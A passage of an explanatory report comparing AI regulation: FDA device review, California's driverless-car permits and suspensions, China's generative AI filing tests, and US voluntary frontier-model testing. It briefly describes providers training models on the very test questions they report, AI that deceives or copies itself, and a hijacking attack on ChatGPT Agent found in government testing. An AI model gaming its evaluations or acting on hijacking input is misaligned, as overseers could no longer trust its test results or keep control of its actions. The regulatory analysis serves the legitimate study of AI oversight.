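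The triage program from the section on NIST would probably need authorisation too. It reads only nurses' notes, so it meets the first condition, but a nurse with a full waiting room has little time to check why it ranked one patient above another. The FDA has still not defined when a decision is "time-critical", and a vendor could argue that its program only organises information.

### Generative AI

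By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Some recent products come close, such as DeepHealth's chest X-ray program, which is built on a foundation model, a large model trained for many purposes. DeepHealth announced the program's clearance that same month, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). But the program marks suspected abnormalities on an image, so the FDA can count its hits and misses in the usual way.

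A program that writes free text is harder to test. A drafted radiology report can name the right disease but the wrong lung, or mention a tumour only in the last line. Reviewers would have to decide what counts as an error before they could calculate sensitivity. The program may also write a different draft if it is given the same scan again.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. The agency suggests judging risk on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a leaflet would be low on both, and a system that orders drugs by itself would be high on both. The FDA also proposes gathering evidence through a "competency assessment", which begins with benchmark tests outside the clinic and then confirms the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's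 *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. This process is closer to how a medical school examines a student than to the BriefCase study.

Comments closed on 19 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

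In March the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients, and Harrison.ai announced the same status for its report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Breakthrough status gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority in review, but not permission to sell.

### Who does the reviewing

In 2025 the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route, about one every working day, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Reviewing each device requires people who understand both the statistics and the medicine.

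In February 2025 the government dismissed many recently hired FDA staff, including device reviewers, and called some back within weeks. In March the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency. It said the cut would spare reviewers, but they also depend on support staff. The FDA doesn't appear to publish how many of its current staff can assess AI, so it is hard to tell whether capacity has recovered. The agency's leadership has also changed, and an acting commissioner was in charge by August 2026.

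Fees from device makers pay for much of the FDA's review work. The current fee agreement expires in September 2027, and the FDA held a public meeting on its renewal in the summer of 2026. The new agreement will strongly affect how many reviewers the agency can hire as the number of applications grows.

### A petition to skip the queue

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a clearance for a similar type. The maker would instead follow rules on transparency and training and a plan for monitoring the product after sale, as Carey describes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

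Harrison.ai makes its case in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. Radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, while the company's American clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans combined. The United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and an X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital can wait a long time to be read. The company says that makers quietly remove features to get through review, and that the FDA doesn't track how often this happens.

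Harrison.ai would profit from the exemption, and the availability of a tool in other countries doesn't show that patients there are better off. But the company is right that delay can harm patients. If a program finds lung cancers that a tired radiologist would miss, some of those cancers go undetected each month the program is delayed, and recall databases don't include those patients.

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. It said that success with one product doesn't prove that a company can test the next one properly, and that the petition included no way for the agency to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a faulty program. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The RSNA (2026),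 a society of radiologists and other imaging professionals, also opposed it.

According to the FDA's letter, over several years the agency put on hold every 510(k) submission that it later cleared under one product code, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers had an earlier clearance. Harrison.ai concludes that the FDA's demands need to be reconsidered, since even experienced companies can't meet them the first time. The FDA concludes that experienced companies still submit weak tests. The FDA's inference is stronger for the question at hand, because the exemption would have let those same companies sell without anyone checking their tests. Still, the fact that every submission was put on hold suggests that the agency could explain its expectations better in advance.

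Review can be both slow and weak. A company may spend a year on a study in which radiologists read hundreds of old scans with and without its program, and the result still won't show whether the program helps patients in an ordinary hospital. Harrison.ai wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone instead. These tests would be quicker, but they wouldn't measure how doctors respond to the alarms, which was a large part of the trouble with Epic's model.

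Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. A chest X-ray program could go on sale after a smaller study, but lose its clearance after, say, two years if the company had not shown how many of its alarms were correct in real hospitals. Patients would get useful tools sooner, and a weak product could not stay on the market indefinitely. Hospitals would have to collect the data, and the FDA would have to be willing to withdraw a product that doctors had come to depend on. The FDA might also need new legal powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether its existing powers are enough to monitor AI devices in use.

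## Driverless cars in California: permits, mileage and suspensions

Like the FDA, California requires a licence before release, but it grants permission to driverless cars in stages. A company must test its cars with a person at the wheel, then without one, before it can apply to open a commercial service. The state can also take permission away, as it did from the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 and, for freeways only, from its rival Waymo in November 2026.

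### Three permits and three agencies

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. It adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For ordinary cars, the main requirements in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* are as follows:

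| Stage | What the company needs first | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trials under controlled conditions, $5 million of cover for damages, a safety case | Drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles at the first stage, a report on crashes, hard braking and system failures, a safety case | Drive with nobody at the wheel, but not charge for rides |
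| Commercial deployment | 50,000 miles at the second stage, a report on crashes, hard braking and cars stuck in traffic, a safety case | Open a service to the public |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. California did not allow trucks over 10,000 pounds to drive themselves until this year, and it requires 500,000 test miles for them at each permit stage.

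A robotaxi company also answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services and decides whether the company may charge fares.

The third agency is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal standards for vehicles but doesn't license them. Carmakers certify their own compliance (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*). Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that the traditional federal standards do not address automated driving, so a car could meet every one of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report crashes. It has also encouraged them for nearly a decade to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products, according to Covington's *California's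 new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

California must then decide whether the car can drive. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires the department to approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules don't define that phrase. They set exact mileage requirements, which measure experience, but no maximum number of crashes or hard-braking events during those miles. A company that crashed four times in its 50,000 miles would still meet the mileage requirement, and the department would have to judge whether four crashes were too many.

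### Why 275 million miles are needed

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. By the rule of three, with miles as the trials, the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers is

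3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required test distance of about 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Proving that the cars are better takes far longer. Suppose they really cause 20% fewer deaths than people do. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and the fleet about 9. But a count that averages 9 often comes out at 6 or 12 by chance, so the result would settle nothing. The gap between the two totals grows in proportion to the distance, while the random variation grows only with its square root, so the gap eventually stands out. With h for the human death rate and r for the fleet's, this happens at

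n = r × (1.645 / (h − r))²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence. The answer is about 5 billion miles, by which point the expected totals are 54 and 43. Even then, the company would have only an even chance of getting a convincing result. For an 80% chance it would need 11 billion miles, or 518 years with the same 100 cars. Since the formula squares the gap, small improvements are hopeless to prove: a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

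Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single one, to show the fleet is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

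By this measure, driving California's required 50,000 miles proves very little. A car that crashed five times as often as human drivers do would still have about a 62% chance of completing those miles without a reported crash. Regulators can use the requirement to reject terrible systems, but not to distinguish good systems from mediocre ones.

Raising the requirement to 275 million miles would not work, because few companies could ever meet it. Delay may also lead to more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars allowed on the road early might improve faster and save more people in the end, but that a crash by an unready car could cause a backlash that stops the industry. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, other kinds of test, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and California's stages roughly follow that advice.

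### What a software update does to the evidence

The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, stresses this assumption in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A fleet that takes 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles will receive many software updates, and strictly speaking, the mileage count restarts with each new version.

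That is too strict in practice. If an update only changes how a car signals before it pulls over, the miles driven before it are still good evidence about how the car brakes. But the company then needs a reason other than the mileage to think the update didn't affect braking.

California requires a company to amend its permit for seven kinds of change, such as new road types, a new car model, or a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. For an ordinary car, the company must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. Software updates are not on the list, so the rules largely leave them to the company. It must apply to add Sunday service, but not to rewrite its braking software for the same cars, roads and hours. The FDA is stricter about significant changes to medical devices.

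The department could ask companies for a short account of each major update, including the tests they repeated. Requiring approval for every update would be worse, because it would also delay urgent safety fixes.

### Cruise: the crash and the missing video

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise, a General Motors company, and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

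On the night of 2 October, a human driver in the city hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her under the car for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video they showed ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that employees had planned to play the video without describing it, that a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging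 aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and it then recalled 950 of them to change the software.

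Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case over its false report. This was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A fine of that size would do little to deter a company with so much at stake, but losing the permit stopped the business within days. The suspension was also a proportionate response to the missing information, because nearly everything the department knows about a driverless car comes from its maker, including the mileage, the crash reports and the safety case. If officials have reason to think that a company leaves out the worst part of a crash, they have much less reason to trust the rest of its evidence.

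Under the 2026 rules, the department may suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and with 30 days' notice if anything the company submits is incorrect or misleading. It can also impose narrower restrictions, such as limits on the number of cars or on the roads and weather in which they drive.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has now driven far enough for some of the comparisons that were impossible in 2016. It says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

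The total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it doesn't prove the same thing, because the software has changed many times and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because the 82% difference is large and based on hundreds of crashes.

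The result still depends on the human figure of 3.77. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, describe the basic method, which Waymo has since extended:

1. Take the crashes that police recorded in the areas where Waymo operates, and divide them by the miles that people drove there.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, and leave out freeways.
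3. Raise the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The third step looks the most suspicious because it raises the human rate, but even without it, that rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The adjustment is also reasonable, because Waymo has to report even trivial collisions, while people often settle theirs privately. However, the 32% estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ by city.

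The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. It is more independent than Waymo's staff, although Waymo's website lists it under research partners. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco.

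Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90%. The two figures are compatible, because Waymo counted crashes with injuries and used later data, while the IIHS counted crashes in general from 2021 to 2024. But an official setting a limit for San Francisco would get very different answers depending on which crashes they counted and which human drivers they used for comparison.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the IIHS called the data promising but narrow. *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists some of the IIHS's reservations. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below about 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes injure fewer people. Waymo's cars also drove nearly half their miles empty, so they often had no occupants who could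 be injured.

It is fair to object that empty robotaxis lower the injury figures, but they can't explain all of Waymo's results. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, a measure that depends much less on whether anyone was in the robotaxi. An American association of mutual insurers wants claims data, including who caused each crash and what the repairs cost, before its members price these cars differently. Such data would also be useful to regulators, because insurers lose money if they get it wrong.

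### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company from driving its autonomous cars on any freeway in the state.

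KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from doing it again. The department cited the earlier restrictions and corrective measures, which had evidently not solved the problem. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has solved it.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that the company nevertheless paused freeway rides in its other cities, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway service.

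Waymo could point out that people also drive into construction zones, where crashes kill more than 800 people a year in the United States. An outsider can't calculate whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers without knowing how many freeway closures the cars had passed safely.

The department didn't need that comparison. Its rules define an "imminent hazard" as a substantial likelihood that someone may be severely injured before an investigation can finish. A car that enters a closed lane at speed, with workers on foot nearby, fits that definition even if the lane is empty. Software errors also come in clusters. Three cars running the same program made the same mistake at the same closure, whereas when one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next will probably notice them.

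Crash statistics would not have revealed this problem, because a car that enters a closure and hits nothing adds safe miles to the record. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves freeways out of the human figures. The ban was therefore consistent with a very good record on city streets, and the department sensibly let the city service continue. It did not consider a similar partial restriction when it suspended Cruise.

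By 30 November, Waymo had issued two more recalls on a single day, one of them before it had a fix, according to the car news site Carscoops. California's rules allow the department to immediately suspend any car with an open federal recall that concerns its driving system, but don't require it to. The department probably shouldn't suspend cars for a minor fault.

### Safety cases: an argument in place of a mileage total

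Companies can't drive enough miles before release to prove their cars safe, so they have to combine different kinds of evidence. A safety case sets out how that evidence fits together. Under California's definition, it must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and cover 14 subjects, including testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and misuse by passengers.

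For freeway closures, the argument might run like this:

1. **Claim.** The car will not enter a closed lane while workers could be there.
2. **Argument.** It recognises cones, barriers and signs. If it misses them, its map shows planned closures. If the two disagree, it slows down and asks a remote employee for help.
3. **Evidence.** The company has results from simulations, from a test track and from real closures, and records of how quickly its employees respond.

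A critic can challenge each step. For example, the simulations may not include a closure that the crew marked with a few flares, or the map may be an hour out of date. After an update, the company can work out which evidence is still valid and repeat only the affected tests, which it couldn't do with only a mileage total.

The best-known guide is UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists many hazards, each of which a developer must either address or justify ignoring. It also calls for an independent assessment and for performance indicators that would reveal false claims in the safety case once the cars are on the road. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Companies complained that California's definition goes further than UL 4600, but the department kept it, according to Covington.

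Britain has gone further than California in defining how safe driverless cars must be. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case to get authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, so a company that acted as Cruise did could be prosecuted in Britain under the licensing law itself. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

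The British comparison with careful drivers is stricter than Waymo's comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and exhausted ones. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of the fatal crashes that Kalra and Paddock cite. The British comparison is also harder to make, because no police database lists the miles that careful drivers cover. If their death rate were half the average, the 275 million miles required would become 550 million.

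The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it, and a company that wants a permit will look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the safety case's writers had missed the danger, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Applicants in California only have to describe their safety case and the evidence for it, although the department can demand more and consult outside experts. Its reviewers need enough time and expertise to find gaps in the case.

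The department could also ask a company that applies to use freeways to commit, before it starts, to a maximum number of entries into closed lanes per million freeway miles, and to agree to leave the freeways if it exceeds that number. The department would then have a limit to enforce before anyone got hurt, and the company would know in advance what would make it lose the permit.

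## China's registration of generative AI services: numerical pass marks before release

China sets numerical pass marks for generative AI services. Before offering the public a chatbot or image generator, a company must show the authorities, among other things, that at least 90% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were acceptable. The EU AI Act sets no such number. But part of the Chinese test measures whether a model follows the government's political rules.

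### Which services need approval

Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that uses AI only within its own business, so the supermarket chain from earlier sections could rank job applicants in Shanghai without this approval.

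Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" have the heaviest duties. Regulators interpret this phrase to include most publicly available chatbots, although it seems to describe social networks.

Chinese providers deal with three procedures that have confusingly similar names:

| Procedure | Who needs it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation feeds, AI voices and similar services | The provider describes its algorithm and assesses it |
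| Local registration | Providers of apps that call a model someone else has already filed | The provincial internet office records the app |
| Service filing | Providers that offer the public a model of their own | The provincial office reviews test results, then the CAC decides |

Algorithm filing is the oldest of the filing requirements. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, trace it to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and on synthetic media from January 2023. A provider can complete it within days of launching, and officials mainly check that the documents are complete. A generative AI provider may need both an algorithm filing and a service filing, and a company that advertises its "CAC filing" may have only the algorithm filing, which is easier to get.

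Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained a general-purpose chatbot. Its service filing goes roughly like this:

1. It tests the model and the training data, or hires an outside assessor, and writes a report with a verdict on each requirement. If its own staff do the work, the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters must sign.
2. It applies to the internet office of its province, which reviews the report.
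3. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC for the final decision.
4. The CAC adds the chatbot to a public list, and the start-up displays the model's name and filing number in its app.

The rules for the report come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), published by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. A provider that misses a requirement can explain why and describe how it plans to meet it, and the overall verdict is then "partially met". The document doesn't specify whether officials should reject such an application.

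### The pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over the main figures from TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The English translation of State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives them as follows:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
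| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended. Only the 90% figure is in the main text, and the other figures in the table are in an appendix "for reference". But the standard's stated purpose is to support filing, so the start-up would be unwise to ignore the appendix.

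An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state and breaches of privacy. The start-up has people check a sample of answers and also checks a sample with software, for example by searching for keywords.

The two refusal tests complement each other because a chatbot could pass the first by refusing every question and the second by answering every question, but neither approach would pass both.

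The start-up must also sample each source of training data, such as a website, both before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the start-up must not use that source. It must then filter everything it keeps. Even so, the manual check's 96% pass mark is loose for a large dataset. If the start-up trains on a billion documents, 40 million of them could contain forbidden material and the dataset could still pass.

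### What 90% of 1,000 questions proves

Suppose exactly 900 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers are acceptable. It passes with 100 bad answers. If the questions are a fair sample of risky questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of bad answers is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.10 ± 0.019

or about 8% to 12%. A narrow pass is therefore weak evidence that the model really meets the 90% mark. A model with a true rate of 11% would pass about one time in six, and the standard doesn't limit how often a provider may repeat the test. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 10%, the start-up would need no more than about 84 bad answers.

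Now suppose five million people each ask the chatbot two questions a day. Ten percent of ten million is a million bad answers, but that estimate is far too high. The test concentrates on risky subjects, whereas most users want help with homework or a recipe. The expected number of bad answers to risky questions is

questions per day × share that are as risky as the test questions × rate of bad answers to such questions

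If one question in 1,000 is that risky, the model gives 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.10, or 1,000 bad answers a day. If one in 100 is, it gives 10,000. The test measures only how often the model answers risky questions badly, and the start-up can't know what share of questions are risky until people use the service. The standard defines the model's output as what it produces before any further processing, so filters in the finished app may stop some of these answers from reaching users.

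The pass mark gives every failure the same weight. The bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, so about 25 of them would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably would use only a quarter of its 100 permitted failures. It could also pass the first refusal test, which allows 15 wrong answers out of 300, since only about 12 of those questions might concern terrorism. An official who read the answers would presumably object, but a separate limit for each of the gravest risks would be safer.

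### Safety, reliability and political control

The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each of the 31 risks. Added up by group, the minimums show what the test emphasises:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
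| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 2 | 40 |

The provider decides how to distribute the other 870 questions in a bank of 2,000.

Only the last group concerns whether answers are correct, and it applies to sensitive uses such as medical and financial information. The standard requires all providers to take technical measures to improve accuracy but sets no numerical threshold, so a general-purpose chatbot that got half its arithmetic wrong could still pass. It uses "reliability" to mean that answers are well organised and useful, not that the model performs consistently, and it doesn't require anyone to check whether repeating a question changes the answer.

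The middle three groups cover harms that many other countries also regulate. The first group includes ordinary subjects for a safety test, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. It also includes harming the "national image" and undermining "social stability", and testing for these protects the government from criticism. "False and harmful information" could be of either kind, depending on who decides what is false.

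Political control can conflict with accuracy. A truthful account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would almost certainly count as a failure. A provider also can't pass by having its model refuse every question about China, because the questions the model should answer must cover the country's political system, beliefs and history.

### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed 1,245 service filings and 955 local registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They completed 133 of those filings and 224 of the registrations in September and October. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers therefore completed 497 filings in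 the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

Foreign companies must also file. According to a related headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple completed a filing in November to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

In Beijing the average filing now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). City officials say they shortened the process by advising applicants one-on-one. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in China, and provinces with less experience may be slower. The CAC doesn't appear to publish how many applications it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test is to pass.

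### What happens to services that skip it

The measures allow officials to warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign whose first phase included removing unauthorised AI applications (CGTN, *China launches crackdown on abuse of AI technology*, 2025). By June, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products (CGTN, *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). That November, Shanghai's regulator had app stores remove 54 non-compliant apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change (MLex, *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown*, 2025).

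A second campaign began in April 2026, and this time the CAC listed missing filings and registrations first among its targets. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The totals for both campaigns also cover offences such as unlabelled AI images, so they don't show how many services lacked a filing.

Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes ten enforcement cases from September, two of which involved AI services that had skipped the required security assessment. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that relayed questions to several other companies' models. Officials warned it, ordered it to correct the problem and took action against the people responsible. In Sichuan, officials took a chatbot and image generation service offline, partly because it also failed to label its output. Six other companies in the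 notice were fined, but these two were not.

The penalties are more serious than they look, because a chatbot that can't reach its users earns nothing. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI apps had a filing. Such checks make unfiled apps more likely to be detected, at little cost to the state. The duty to display a filing number also helps with detection, because a user or competitor can look the number up. In New York, by contrast, someone who finds no bias audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

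### A workable licence, or censorship with a pass mark?

Chinese officials present the rules as support for the industry's healthy development (Cao, *China bolsters governance as AI usage, popularity rise*, 2025). China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier, and 602 million by December (TMTPost, *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln*, 2026). This growth makes it hard to argue that the rules have stifled the market, though it doesn't show that they helped.

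The stronger argument for the system is that applicants can prepare. The start-up in Hangzhou can run the test on its own and see how close it is to 90%, while the European CV company has no such target. A small firm that builds on a filed model can use the simpler local registration.

Critics point to the system's purpose. Zou and Zhang, academics in Sydney and Beijing, write that the measures particularly target the safety of information content. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both versions of the test, notes that some of the listed risks are recognised internationally and others are specific to China's "tightly censored" internet. A filing number therefore partly certifies that a service complies with the state's political restrictions.

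Providers can also train their models specifically to pass the test. The standard suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. Since they also assemble the question banks for the assessment, they could train the model on the same questions they later report results for. The standard calls for monthly updates to the question banks, but these help only if the new questions really differ from the old ones. Regulators could solve most of the problem by testing each model on secret questions, as NIST does with hidden data on its test platform.

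Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which take the test, are among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. Its opening pages name these organisations and the main individual drafters, which is more than the public can learn about the committee that writes the EU's AI standards.

In a note to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. The doubt seems justified for updates, since the standard relies on providers to reassess their own models after important changes. It applies less to the initial filing, which officials and app stores can check by looking for a filing number.

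A country without political censorship could adopt China's testing method but replace the questions with ones on medicine, law and arithmetic. It could still publish sample sizes and pass marks, and keep the paired tests of what a model should and should not refuse to answer.

Neither version of the test sets a pass mark for the most extreme dangers. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It didn't describe a test for any of these abilities, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

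## Frontier models: voluntary testing and developers' own safety rules

American and European laws, like China's test, set no pass mark for a model's ability to help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. The US government tests some frontier models for such abilities before release, but only if the developer agrees. California, New York and the EU have binding rules for these models, but under all three, the developer largely writes the safety rules it must follow.

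### The Center's agreements

The government's main tester is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, according to the news service ArcaMax. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for skill in biology, computer attacks and software development.

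Such testing can find faults. In 2025 the Center's staff discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the model could have taken control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

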